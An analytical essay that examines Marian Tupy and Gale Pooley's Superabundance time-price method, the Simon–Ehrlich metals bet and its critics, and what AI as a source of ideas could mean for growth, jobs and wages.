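# Marian Tupy's Superabundance argument and the case for optimism about AI

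## Marian Tupy and how Superabundance measures prosperity

Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley use the word "superabundance" to mean that basic goods have become easier to afford at a faster rate than the human population has grown. Their 2022 book of that title takes the optimistic side in an old debate over whether more people must mean scarcer resources. Their argument is relevant to artificial intelligence because they attribute abundance to new ideas, which AI may also supply. How far the argument applies to AI depends first on what they measured.

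Tupy grew up in communist Czechoslovakia. In an interview with The Atlas Society (2023), which promotes the ideas of the novelist Ayn Rand, he recalled being an anti-socialist from about age ten, strongly encouraged by his grandparents. He later moved with his parents to South Africa. Reading Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* gave him something to support, and the poverty he saw in Africa sharpened his interest in why some countries escape it. According to the Cato Institute's *Marian L. Tupy*, he earned an undergraduate degree in international relations and classics at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and a doctorate in international relations at St Andrews in Scotland. He is now a senior fellow at Cato, a libertarian think tank in Washington.

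He also founded and edits HumanProgress.org, a Cato project that publishes articles, a podcast, data on living standards and a yearly index of resource abundance. According to *Who We Are*, the site's description of itself, its main funders are the John Templeton Foundation and the Searle Freedom Trust, and its datasets come from outside bodies. A small Cato staff runs it under Tupy. The advisory board listed in *Our Team* includes the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Angus Deaton and Joel Mokyr, and Pooley. The project also has a thesis. In a request for $217,000, Cato told the John Templeton Foundation that it wanted to teach the public how progress and economic freedom are linked.

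Pooley, an associate professor of business management at Brigham Young University–Hawaii and the founder of a real estate valuation firm, began working with Tupy after a phone call about a bet.

### The bet on five metals

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the coming years. Julian Simon, an economist at the University of Maryland, expected resources to become more abundant. He reasoned that a shortage raises prices, and high prices lead people to use less, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle, until the material costs less than it did before the shortage. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and assigned $200 to each. Simon would pay them the difference if the basket's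 inflation-adjusted price had risen after ten years, and they would pay him if it had fallen.

The world's population grew by a fifth over the decade. Tupy and Pooley give the figures for the bet in a 2021 essay, which appears with its critics' replies in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. The price of the basket of metals went from $1,000 to $1,003.93, while prices in general rose by more than 57 percent. The basket would have had to cost about $1,580 to keep pace with inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for the difference of $576.07. In real terms, the basket had become 36 percent cheaper.

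Tupy later wrote a paper that brought the comparison up to 2017. He told The Atlas Society that Pooley then called him and asked what would happen if they compared the metals with wages instead of adjusting only for inflation. Between 1980 and 1990 the world's economic output per hour worked rose by about 67 percent in money terms, so the basket took almost 40 percent fewer hours of work to buy. That is slightly more than the 36 percent fall in its inflation-adjusted price. Over a century the difference between the two measures becomes large, because small yearly gains of pay over prices compound.

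### Time prices and the abundance formulas

The time price of a good is the time a person must work to buy it. Three formulas carry the whole method:

- Time price = money price ÷ hourly income
- Abundance multiplier = old time price ÷ new time price
- Population-level abundance = abundance multiplier × (new population ÷ old population)

Tupy uses the example of a chocolate bar. It costs $1 when the buyer earns $10 an hour, so its time price is 6 minutes of work. Ten years later, the bar costs $2 but the buyer earns $30 an hour, so the time price has dropped to 4 minutes. The multiplier is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. An hour of work used to buy 10 bars and now buys 15, which is 50 percent more, even though the money price has doubled.

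In that example, a one-third fall in the time price is equivalent to a 50 percent rise in abundance. The gap between the two percentages widens quickly as the fall gets larger. A 50 percent fall in the time price means 100 percent more abundance, and a 90 percent fall means 900 percent more, so the large numbers in Tupy and Pooley's work need to be read with some care.

Because price and pay are both in the money of the day, the calculation needs no inflation index, which avoids a choice economists argue over a good deal. According to a review from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), economists had long known of time prices, and Tupy and Pooley contributed the laborious work of assembling the data. Coy (2023), in *An Economic Case Against Environmental Doomsayers*, cites their calculation that buying an hour of artificial light took 5.37 hours of labor in 1800 and takes about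 0.16 seconds today.

The third formula is a direct reply to Ehrlich. Tupy (2026) illustrates the fear of overpopulation with a pizza whose slices get smaller as more people share it. In his and Pooley's version, personal abundance is the size of one slice and population-level abundance is the size of the whole pizza. If both the slices and the number of people eating grow, the pizza must have grown faster than either.

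When Tupy used average American wages to calculate time prices, critics told him that the pay of people like Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos distorted the result. For the long American series, Tupy and Pooley therefore use the wages of blue-collar manufacturing workers and of unskilled workers such as janitors, because good records for both groups go back to the eighteenth century. This answers the objection only for the United States. For the world as a whole, they divide each country's output by the hours its people work, and output per hour includes profits and rents that wage earners don't receive. On that measure, time prices would fall even in a country where all the gains went to the owners of capital.

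### What the figures show

In *AMA*, an online question session about the book, Pooley and Tupy give its main result for the five metals. The metals' time price for US blue-collar workers fell by 89.2 percent between 1900 and 2018. The work that bought one unit in 1900 bought 9.28 units in 2018, a gain in personal abundance of 828 percent. The 2021 essay gives these figures as 9.26 and 826 percent, and the difference is due to rounding.

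The book's broader measure covers fifty commodities, from uranium and crude oil to rice, coffee and wool. Pooley and Tupy update it every year. The latest edition, the *Simon Abundance Index* (2026), shows that all fifty were more abundant in 2025 than in 1980.

| Basket and hourly income | Period | Fall in time price | Abundance multiplier | Population multiplier | Population-level multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
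| Five metals, US blue-collar | 1900–2018 | 89.2% | 9.26 | 4.30 | 39.84 |
| Five metals, US unskilled | 1900–2018 | 82.6% | 5.75 | 4.30 | 24.73 |
| Five metals, world average | 1980–2018 | 57.3% | 2.34 | 1.71 | 4.01 |
| Fifty commodities, world average | 1980–2025 | 70.9% | 3.44 | 1.85 | 6.36 |

The first row's multiplier of 9.26 is higher than simple division of the 2021 essay's inputs gives. The metals' prices rose by an average of 3,660 percent, to 37.6 times their old level, while blue-collar compensation rose by 22,800 percent, to 229 times. Those figures imply that the time price fell by about 84 percent, a multiplier of 6.1. A different way of averaging the five metals might explain the gap. *Luck or Insight*, a 2020 article by Pooley and Tupy, runs the same comparison to 2019, and its figures are consistent. Prices rose 30-fold and hourly income 236-fold, so the time price fell by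 87.2 percent, a multiplier of 7.84. The amount of these metals that an hour of blue-collar work buys has clearly grown several times over, but whether the factor is six, eight or nine depends on the averaging method and the end year.

Janitors, in the unskilled row, gained a lot, but less than factory workers did. Part of the difference may come from the data, because the blue-collar series measures compensation, which includes pay and benefits such as health insurance, while the unskilled series measures wages.

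Tupy and Pooley also use the word "superabundance" inconsistently. *Superabundance* applies it when the abundance of resources grows faster than population, and Tupy's explanation to The Atlas Society makes clear that he means what one person can buy. If population grows by 2 percent and that kind of abundance by 1 percent, he calls the result only "increasing abundance." In the 2026 index, however, he and Pooley compare population growth with *population-level* abundance. Population growth is already one of the two factors in that measure, so it outgrows population whenever time prices fall at all. Anand Shankar, a doctoral student who answered a reader's question in Iowa State University's *Is the Simon abundance index any good?*, made a similar complaint, that including population in the formula pushes the index up. The end of the 2026 report also confuses the two measures, describing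 the planet as more than six times better supplied "per capita" when the figure per person is 3.44.

The long record still supports Tupy and Pooley on the stricter test, but less strongly. By their figures, the five metals became 1.75 percent more abundant per year for blue-collar workers from 1900 to 2019, while world population grew 1.33 percent per year. For unskilled workers, abundance grew 1.34 percent per year, almost the same rate as population.

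### Was Simon lucky?

Simon won a bet that covered only one decade and one basket of commodities. In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) replayed it for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008, using prices adjusted for consumer inflation. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the time, with an average return of 12.8 percent. If the bet had run for 25 years, he would still have won 59.5 percent of the time. The decade of the actual bet was among the fifteen worst ten-year periods for Ehrlich's side.

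In *Luck or Insight*, Pooley and Tupy reply to an earlier draft of that study, which had nearly identical figures, and change its method in two ways. First, they replace inflation-adjusted prices with time prices based on blue-collar pay, and extend the data to 2019. Simon then wins 54.2 percent of the bets, with an average return of 2.22 percent. Next, they invoke a clause in the original contract that would have voided the bet if the United States had been at war when the bet ended. They count Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror as wars, along with the two world wars. This cuts the number of bets from 110 to 73, of which Simon wins 69.9 percent.

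The first change is reasonable, but it answers a different question. Kiel and colleagues wanted to know whether metals became more expensive relative to other goods, while Pooley and Tupy ask whether they became more expensive relative to an hour's pay. Pay can rise because farms and factories become more productive, even if copper is no easier to get. According to a comparison quoted in Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*, the five metals cost about the same after inflation as they did in 1900, yet the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. This counts against Ehrlich's view that rising demand would drive prices up. It also means that most of the long fall in these metals' time prices came from higher pay. Time prices therefore show what workers can afford, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular metal is becoming harder to obtain.

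The war clause is much harder to justify. Wars do disturb metal markets, but the War on Terror includes the commodity boom of the 2000s, and the ten years to 2008 gave Ehrlich the best return that Kiel and colleagues found in their data. Leaving out the years that went worst for Simon naturally improves his score. Even without the war clause, his score of 54.2 percent is only slightly better than chance.

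Each of these percentages rests on fewer separate trials than it seems to, because neighboring ten-year periods share nine years. McClintick and Emmett, whose 2005 article Kiel and colleagues cite, looked at the ten separate decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five by large margins. He would also have won a bet over the whole century. In their online session, Pooley and Tupy more or less concede the short-run point, saying that one can always find a decade in which prices went up or down. They rest their case on the long trend.

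The choice of starting year matters for the long trend. By the authors' calculation, which uses yearly average prices and world output per hour, the multiplier for the five metals had reached 2.21 by 1990 and was 2.34 in 2018. Almost all of the gain since 1980 came in the ten years of Simon's bet, and the next 28 years added about 6 percent.

*Better lucky than good*, a paper by Emmett and Grabowski that treats the bet as a financial trade, says in a passage quoted by the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022) that Simon should have bet on as many resources as possible, because a few metals can easily move against the general trend by chance. The fifty-commodity index is broader, but it also starts in 1980 and has had bad stretches. It fell in the early 2000s and again during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and at 636.4 in 2025 it was still below its 2020 peak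 of 700.8. The book's longer series are better evidence. Robert Whaples, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, describes sets of 37 commodities going back to 1960 and 40 going back to 1900, as well as a comparison of 35 everyday items in the 1979 Sears Christmas catalog with their 2019 equivalents at Walmart. Time prices for most kinds of household goods in that comparison fell by 70 to 75 percent.

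### Health care, education and Baumol's explanation

Commodities and manufactured goods are only part of what people buy. In their online session, Pooley and Tupy say the only things that have not become more abundant seem to be products shaped by government regulation and subsidies, "like health care and education."

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol developed a different explanation, which doesn't involve government. Suppose a teacher earns $20 an hour and teaches 20 children, so each child's share of an hour's lesson costs $1. A parent who also earns $20 an hour works 3 minutes to pay for it. Now suppose better machines triple pay in the factories. The school has to triple the teacher's pay as well or lose her to a factory, but she still teaches 20 children at a time. Each child's share now costs $3, the parent earns $60 an hour, and the time price is still 3 minutes. Meanwhile,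 the time prices of factory goods have fallen, so school looks expensive by comparison.

Education and medicine have become more expensive relative to televisions, but that isn't evidence against regulation, because Baumol's account predicts the same thing. On its own, though, his account predicts a flat time price. If families must work longer than before to pay for a year of college or a hospital stay, something else is also raising the time price. Patients may be getting more treatment, doctors' pay may have risen faster than the blue-collar pay in the formula, or rules may limit supply while subsidies raise demand. Tupy and Pooley's explanation could well account for some of the increase, but they would have to separate its effect from the others.

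Whaples notes that *Superabundance* barely covers the time prices of services other than cosmetic procedures and computing, and he suspects a shortage of data. This is a serious gap because services take up most of household spending in rich countries. Productivity also grows more slowly in services, and the economist Giorgos Kallis, replying to Tupy and Pooley in Cato Unbound, cites research by Dietrich Vollrath that attributes part of the slowdown in rich economies to the shift toward them. The ninefold increase since 1900 in the amount of metal an hour's work buys therefore overstates how much workers' living standards have improved.

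### What time prices leave out

A time price includes only the costs that somebody charges for. If a mine poisons a river and pays nothing for the damage, the metal is cheap and the index records abundance. Kallis accepts that Ehrlich was wrong about famine, but argues that "the problem now is not scarcity, but damage," and cites a United Nations panel that blames resource use for 80 percent of global biodiversity loss. He adds that commodity prices reflect investors' beliefs about the future more than physical supply.

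Tupy and Pooley answered that rich economies are learning to do more with less. They cited Andrew McAfee's finding that American use of 66 out of 72 resources has passed its peak, and Tupy noted that the world's carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of output fell by 41 percent between 1960 and 2014. Kallis replied that much of the apparent saving comes from factories moving abroad, and that the atmosphere responds to total emissions. Kallis has the stronger argument on climate, because Tupy himself acknowledged that total emissions were still rising in 2019.

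Peter Coy, a *New York Times* writer who agrees with most of the book, thought its authors had not taken climate change nearly seriously enough. When he asked them about it, Tupy replied that there was "something to" a carbon tax, though he worried about its effect on poor countries' exports. Such a tax would raise the time price of coal and oil, and the index would count that as a loss of abundance even if the tax prevented harm worth far more than the extra minutes of work.

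## AI as a new source of ideas

Time prices show that an hour of work buys more than it used to, but not why. Tupy and Pooley's explanation is that people come up with ideas, so a larger population comes up with more of them. If AI can have ideas too, abundance could keep increasing after the population stops growing, and their case for a growing population would be much weaker.

### From people to resources

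In a 2026 lecture in Melbourne, which became the Centre for Independent Studies' *Humankind and the infinite resource base*, Tupy argued that more people have more ideas. Those ideas lead to inventions and innovations, which raise productivity and then living standards. Population size matters because only a small fraction of people ever invent anything. His example is Norman Borlaug, whose disease-resistant wheat greatly increased harvests. A world of eight billion people should contain more inventors like him than a world of one billion.

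Population can't be the whole explanation, because China had the most people for many centuries and was still poor. Tupy dates China's rise to the economic liberalization of the late 1970s. In his theory, freedom lets people exchange unorthodox ideas and lets markets sort the good ones from the bad. As he told The Atlas Society, the market has to choose between VHS and Betamax, or between one solar panel and another.

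The last step in Tupy's argument links knowledge to resources. He points out that a working Lamborghini worth $250,000 and a wrecked one worth $5,000 contain the same atoms, so the difference in value comes from how the atoms are arranged. People once melted sand to make beads and now use glass in microchips. But rearranging atoms takes energy, and he concedes that the energy required can determine whether it is worth doing. Physicists already know how to turn lead into gold, but he says it would cost quadrillions of dollars an ounce.

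Pooley gave a more abstract version of the argument in the 2023 online session about the book. He takes three propositions from George Gilder, a technology writer who co-founded the Discovery Institute, where Pooley is a senior fellow. The first is that wealth is knowledge, since cave dwellers had the same natural resources as people today but knew far less about using them. The second is that growth is learning. Billions of people each hold small pieces of knowledge, firms combine the pieces into products, and markets test the products. The third is that money is time, which leads to time prices. Pooley derives from these a "theorem" that time can measure the growth of knowledge. "Theorem" is too strong a word, because time prices also fall when workers get more machines or when a cartel breaks up.

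He also says that he and Tupy offer no explicit model of innovation, because innovation always comes as a surprise and nobody can model surprises. But economists do model the overall rate of innovation, even though they can't predict particular inventions, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. The closest Pooley and Tupy come to a model is a ratio. Between 1900 and 2018, they say, each 1 percent increase in the US population went with a 3.22 percent increase in the amount of the five metals that an hour of blue-collar work could buy. However, the total increases they give, 828 percent for the metals and 330.3 percent for population, imply a ratio of about 2.5. A ratio like this can also be calculated for any two things that grow over a century, whether or not one causes the other.

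### What Tupy and Pooley say about AI

In November 2022, about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, Tupy told a technology conference that "the only entity capable of having new ideas is the human brain," though he allowed for AI or supercomputing as a possible exception. *Living in a Superabundant Age*, Mind Matters' report of the talk, describes creativity as unique to human beings, which is a stronger claim than Tupy made.

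He made the same reservation in the Atlas Society interview, which appeared in July 2023 but seems to have been recorded in 2022. Ideas were a product of the human mind "right now," he said, though Elon Musk or somebody else might one day succeed in creating AI. Later in the interview, he said he expected the world's population to peak around 2060. If political freedom shrank as well, he thought, Western growth of 1.5 to 2 percent a year could fall to 1 percent, but AI might enable a smaller population to produce more. After Ehrlich appeared on *60 Minutes*, he similarly told the economics writer James Pethokoukis that advances in AI and more freedom could make up for having fewer brains, and that if neither came, the future could be less prosperous.

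By March 2026 Tupy had said more about AI, as one possible remedy for falling birth rates, and he was skeptical. Women now have 2.2 children on average, down from five in 1968, and he cites a projection of 1.8 by 2050. "In our model, yes, it is a problem," he says of the coming decline. He doubts that subsidies for parents work, and he discusses other remedies, including cheaper housing, artificial wombs with robot nannies, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most mental work. He says AGI could replace humans as a source of ideas, but that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are good at summarizing research and "not very good at coming up with their own ideas."

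His first reason is that developers have trained their models not to hallucinate or otherwise surprise anyone, while new ideas are by definition surprises. His second is that a machine would have to notice that something like gravity needs explaining, as well as find the formula for it. Tupy ends the lecture by saying that highly skilled immigration may be the only thing that can sustain innovation in the short to medium term. In a question session on the same visit, he put the pool of future geniuses at about 180 million people, those with an IQ at least two standard deviations above the mean (Tupy, 2026, *In Conversation with Marian L. Tupy*).

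Pooley has written about AI mainly as a product that is getting cheaper. In *AI Just Got 90 to 99.99 Percent Cheaper*, Pooley (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek matched American systems for about $5 million in training costs instead of $100 million. By the arithmetic of abundance, a 95 percent fall gives 20 units for the price of one. The $5 million excluded the research and experiments before the final training run, so the real saving was smaller. Pooley expects AI to dramatically advance the discovery of knowledge, but he adds that the only intelligence in AI so far has been human.

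Gilder is more dismissive. According to Mind Matters (2023), he called ChatGPT "a consensus engine" that projects past patterns into the future, and he believes no computer will ever reproduce human creativity. If he is right, AI can spread and apply knowledge but will never add to it, and Tupy's worry about falling birth rates stands. Tupy's position is less absolute, as he thinks machines cannot yet produce new ideas.

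### How AI could replace population growth

Growth economists have an equation for the link between researchers and ideas. It is not Tupy and Pooley's, and comes largely from the work of Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford:

- dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

Here A is the stock of useful ideas and dA/dt is the flow of new ones. L is research effort, usually the number of researchers, and δ is how productive that effort is. The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and if it is lower, they partly repeat each other's work. The exponent φ describes how old ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if they help and negative if people found the easy ideas first and the remaining ones are harder.

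Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ·L^λ·A^(φ−1). As long as φ is below 1, the growing stock of ideas pulls this rate down while growing research effort pushes it up. If effort grows at a steady rate n, the two forces balance when ideas grow at

- g = λn/(1−φ)

With λ = 1 and φ = −2, long-run growth is a third of the growth in research effort. If effort rises 3 percent a year, long-run growth is 1 percent, and if effort rises 30 percent a year, it is 10 percent. The table shows how the growth rate would change from a starting point of 1 percent.

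| Research effort | Growth of ideas at the start | After 25 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 30% a year | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Rises 3% a year | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Stays constant | 1% | 0.57% | 0.25% |
| Falls 1% a year | 1% | 0.47% | 0.13% |

The last two rows quantify Tupy's worry. If research effort fell by 1 percent every year, the stock of ideas would never rise more than 59 percent above its starting level. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Is progress possible in an empty world?*, hints that the answer depends on AI, and the equation shows why it might, because L does not have to consist of people. If AI systems can do research, effort grows with their number and ability, and long-run growth no longer depends on how many children people have.

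Pooley's article suggests that this kind of effort could grow very fast. It quotes the investor Cathie Wood's estimate that the cost of running AI has been falling by 85 to 90 percent, apparently per year. At that pace, the same budget buys roughly seven to ten times as much AI as the year before. Research would not necessarily grow as fast as computing, but even a small fraction of that increase would exceed 30 percent.

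The increase would have to continue, though. A single tenfold jump in research effort would raise growth from 1 percent to 10 percent at first, but the rate would then fall back toward its old level. The stock of ideas would end up a little over twice as large as it would have been without the jump. If Tupy's other remedy, more freedom, makes researchers more productive, it raises δ, and a one-time rise in δ also boosts growth only temporarily. Extending freedom to more countries could therefore delay the slowdown he fears from a shrinking population, but in this model it couldn't prevent it.

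AI would also weaken an inference that Tupy draws from the historical data. He told The Atlas Society that because abundance has grown faster than population, people on average must create more than they consume. If machines supply many of the ideas, abundance could outgrow population without showing what an additional person contributes. The test for superabundance would also become easier to pass. In a country where the population is shrinking, any increase in what an hour of work buys is faster than population growth.

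### Can AI have ideas of its own?

When Tupy expressed his doubts in March 2026, many specialists held similar views. According to the blog The Algorithmic Bridge (2026), AI at the end of 2025 was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. Opinion then changed within months. kubuondr (2026), a postdoctoral researcher in Madrid who volunteers for a group that wants to pause AI, wrote that summer that seven weeks earlier mathematicians had been saying AI could carry out research but not decide its direction. A journalist at Quanta Magazine (2026) had started reporting on the subject in late 2025 expecting to find a few niche uses, but became convinced that fundamental change was coming.

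Mathematical results from autumn 2026 contradict the claim that language models are poor at producing ideas. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Rotkiewicz (2026) reports in *Zabije nas AI?* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

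It can be hard to decide who deserves credit for the idea in such cases. Some commentators on an earlier counterexample found by an OpenAI model thought human mathematicians had picked it out of a long transcript of the model's reasoning. AGI Friday's *Copium Copitatus Omnia Copium* calls this wrong and quotes Aaronson, who says the model had recognized the correct idea and noted it in the transcript.

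These proofs also counter Tupy's point about surprise. He treats hallucinations and new ideas as the same kind of thing, so that training a model to avoid one also makes it lose the other. But a proof can surprise everyone and still pass a computer check. OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Developers want to get rid of errors, and they can do that without giving up novelty where someone can check the answer.

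His other requirement, that a machine should notice which problems need solving, is harder to judge from mathematics, because people had posed both the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis long before any AI worked on them. An open problem in mathematics comes with a precise statement and a clear standard of success, whereas Borlaug had to work out which properties of wheat were worth changing and then grow it in a field.

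### Bottlenecks between ideas and output

The slowest remaining steps limit how much even an excellent source of ideas can speed up research. If AI did half the work on a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would finish twice as fast. If AI did 90 percent of the work, it would finish ten times as fast, and no improvement in that 90 percent could make it any faster. A computer can check a proof quickly, but a new drug has to be tested in patients and a new alloy has to be made in a furnace. In the growth equation, a shortage of laboratories or test subjects would make extra AI effort add less and less. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, for example, effort that rises 30 percent a year would give 5 percent growth instead of 10.

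Some work may hardly speed up. Tupy told an Australian audience that a massage in Melbourne today is the same as a massage in ancient Rome, although the masseur now earns far more. He expects nurses to remain expensive too, until there are robotic ones. If AI makes most other things cheap, people will probably spend a growing share of their income on services like these, and new ideas elsewhere will then add less to growth.

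An idea also has to be put into use. Pooley compares DeepSeek to the telegraph, which cut the time to send a message from Missouri to California from 10 days to 10 minutes. But crews first had to spend 112 days in 1861 putting up the line. A better battery designed by AI would likewise have to wait for its factory, and someone would have to decide the factory was worth building.

Tupy's emphasis on freedom is useful here because, if ideas become abundant, the ability to try them out becomes relatively scarce, and laws and habits that slow adoption do more harm than they used to. He seems to recognize this. In the Australian question session, Tupy asked whether the country was open enough, "culturally and institutionally," to adopt new technologies, and remarked that Europeans are not keen on AI. Schools would be a hard test. The subtitle of a September 2025 post listed in Pooley (2025), in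 *Gale Winds*, asks whether AI could cut the $912,281 cost of producing a proficient high school graduate by 99.9 percent, which would leave about $912. Ideas alone wouldn't achieve that, because a school also provides supervision and the company of other children, and parents would have to accept whatever replaced it.

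## AI, jobs and wages

Even if AI supplies many new ideas, most people can buy the resulting goods and services only with what they earn from work. Technological unemployment, a lasting loss of jobs to machines, would therefore threaten Tupy's case for optimism even if prices fell.

Tupy took that possibility seriously in *Will a Robot Take Your Job?* (2017), a column he wrote after chairing a Cato forum on robots. He argued that humanity had adapted to the agricultural, industrial and digital revolutions. American farm workers, for example, fell from 40 percent of the labor force in 1900 to 1.5 percent without mass unemployment. But he also noted that earlier revolutions reduced the need for human hands, while robots may reduce the need for human brains, and that AI might one day make even the highest skills obsolete. People who failed to adapt could end up "jobless, pointless, bewildered,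 lazy and fat." He suspected that people would adapt, perhaps by fusing with the machines, mainly because they had adapted before.

In *What does the history of work tell us about its future?* (2019), Tupy expected robots and AI to displace tens of millions of manufacturing and service workers in rich countries. He thought falling birth rates would probably prevent mass unemployment there, and that innovation in educated, open economies would give displaced workers something to do. He was more pessimistic about Africa, where populations are still growing and where he thought bad schools and rigid labor markets had left countries unprepared.

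The argument that low birth rates protect employment is weaker than it looks, because a smaller population has fewer customers as well as fewer workers, and so fewer jobs. Low birth rates protect employment mainly because retired people keep spending after they stop working.

Neither column considers whether AI could lower the pay of people who keep their jobs. In 2026, a questioner at the Australian Bureau of Statistics told Tupy about tentative evidence that AI was eliminating entry-level jobs for Americans, and called it "a coming argument." Tupy agreed and said that work is a source of meaning as well as money. He then criticized subsidies for people who stay at home, which he put at about $70,000 per family. He didn't say what should happen if AI eliminates the jobs.

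### How cheaper goods create new work

The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of 'White-Collar Bloodbath'?* explains the reasoning that Tupy's columns only sketch. An employer replaces workers with a machine only if the machine's output is cheaper or better, so customers get lower prices or higher quality. If a family's weekly grocery bill falls from $200 to $150, the family has $50 to spend on something else, and somebody has to provide it. Some of the money goes to occupations that would once have sounded absurd, such as pet therapists and "plant nannies." Farming employed about 70 percent of American workers in the mid-nineteenth century and employs 2 percent now. The article quotes the economist Paul Krugman on output per American worker, which has more than quadrupled since 1952. A quarter of the 1952 workforce could now produce what the country produced then, yet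 employment has tripled.

Economists call the belief in a fixed amount of work the "lump of labor" fallacy. Jay Richards, a senior research fellow at the conservative Heritage Foundation, made the fallacy the center of his case in *Human Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Chelsea Follett on Tupy's site, Human Progress. If the amount of work were fixed, he said, the decline of farming would have left almost everyone unemployed. He also recalled a 1960s letter in which a group of scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson that a "cybernetic revolution" would take all the jobs.

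Richards also argues that AI can replace ways of doing things but not people, because machines have no will or point of view. This offers little reassurance about jobs, because an employer who wants a contract checked doesn't need the checker to be conscious. Richards himself expected machines to take over some of the work of coders. He is more persuasive about how quickly jobs can disappear. The move off the farms took generations, while the industry that made and repaired 8-track tapes and players came and went within his lifetime. For someone who has just lost a job and can't pay the mortgage, he says, the prospect of more jobs in two years "still doesn't solve the problem," even if those jobs do appear.

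The lump-of-labor reply is also incomplete, because it gives good reason to think that people will always want more goods and services, but not that other people will provide them. If the family spends its $50 on a dog therapist, a person earns it, but if the family buys lessons from an AI tutor, most of the money goes to whoever owns the software and the computers.

### Why wages matter to the measure

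Time prices depend on both pay and money prices, so a fall in pay can cancel out a fall in price. Superabundance's *The Tupy-Pooley Framework* assumes that this won't usually happen, because new knowledge "both lowers prices and increases wages." For example, it compares a worker with a shovel to the driver of a giant excavator. The excavator raises the driver's pay because someone has to drive it. A self-driving excavator would make digging even cheaper, but the driver would benefit only as a customer.

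Suppose a product costs $10, a worker earns $20 an hour, and AI then halves the price. The table shows how the result depends on the wage.

| | Price | Hourly wage | Time price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 | $20 | 30 minutes |
| Wage holds | $5 | $20 | 15 minutes |
| Wage halves | $5 | $10 | 30 minutes |
| Wage falls further | $5 | $8 | 37.5 minutes |
| No paid work | $5 | none | undefined |

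At $8 an hour, the worker can buy 20 percent less of the product per hour of work, even though it costs half as much. Anything AI doesn't make cheaper becomes much harder to afford. A rent of $1,000 would take 125 hours of work instead of 50. The formula is undefined for a person without paid work, because it would require dividing by zero.

A published index could miss all of this. Tupy and Pooley's world index is based on output per hour, so it can rise while wages fall. Human Progress also publishes an index for the United States, which divides average hourly earnings by consumer prices. According to Human Progress' *A New Way to Understand American Abundance*, an hour of work bought 13.84 percent more in December 2025 than in March 2006. But average earnings cover only people who have jobs. If five workers earn $40 an hour and five earn $20, the average is $30. If AI then eliminates two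 of the $20 jobs, the average rises to $32.50 and the index goes up by about 8 percent, although nobody has had a raise. Average American earnings jumped in April 2020 because so many low-paid workers had lost their jobs. Human Progress does warn in the method notes to its *American Abundance Index* that averages may not reflect individual experiences.

Job counts can mislead too, because an occupation can add jobs while its wages fall. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 percent while their employment grew by 175 percent. They argue that computers took over the simpler parts of the accounting job, which left the expert parts, but took over the expert parts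 of the inventory job, which opened it to almost anyone.

### If AI can do the new jobs as well

The economist Anton Korinek thinks technology's record of creating jobs depended on labor being the bottleneck in production, a condition that AI could remove. According to *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of one of his talks, land was the bottleneck for most of history and people were easy to replace. The Industrial Revolution then made labor the bottleneck. He argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs.

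He expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse. Suppose an architect takes ten hours to draw up a plan, and AI learns to do nine hours of that work for almost nothing. She can now finish ten plans in the time one used to take, and if customers want that many, an hour of her time is worth more than before. Once AI can also do the last hour's work for $1, customers who care only about the plan will not pay her much more than that for it. Moving to a new occupation won't help if AI can learn it as fast as she can. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett argues that AI able to do every kind of labor could push pay below what a person needs to live on.

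One common reply is comparative advantage, the principle that people can profit from specializing even if somebody else is better at everything. The economist Tyler Cowen appeals to it in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, where he predicts more leisure but no mass unemployment. If an hour of AI time can either earn $100 writing software or replace two hours of human tutoring, using it for tutoring means giving up $50 for each hour replaced, so a human tutor can charge up to $50 an hour. This reply depends on AI time staying scarce. If it became so abundant that an hour earned only $6, the tutor could charge no more than $3 an hour, so she would still have work but couldn't live on the pay.

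Other optimists expect people to keep paying for human company and skill. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), the economist Adam Ozimek discusses jobs that machines could in theory have taken over long ago but haven't. Richards says he might prefer handmade shoes to cheaper ones from a machine. They are surely right about some jobs, but the pay in those jobs depends on what other work people can do. Tupy says of his well-paid Melbourne masseur that without that pay "the guy would be doing something else." If AI did those other jobs, many more people would offer massages and the price would drop. The optimists' argument therefore depends on customers paying for enough human service to employ most of the people AI displaces.

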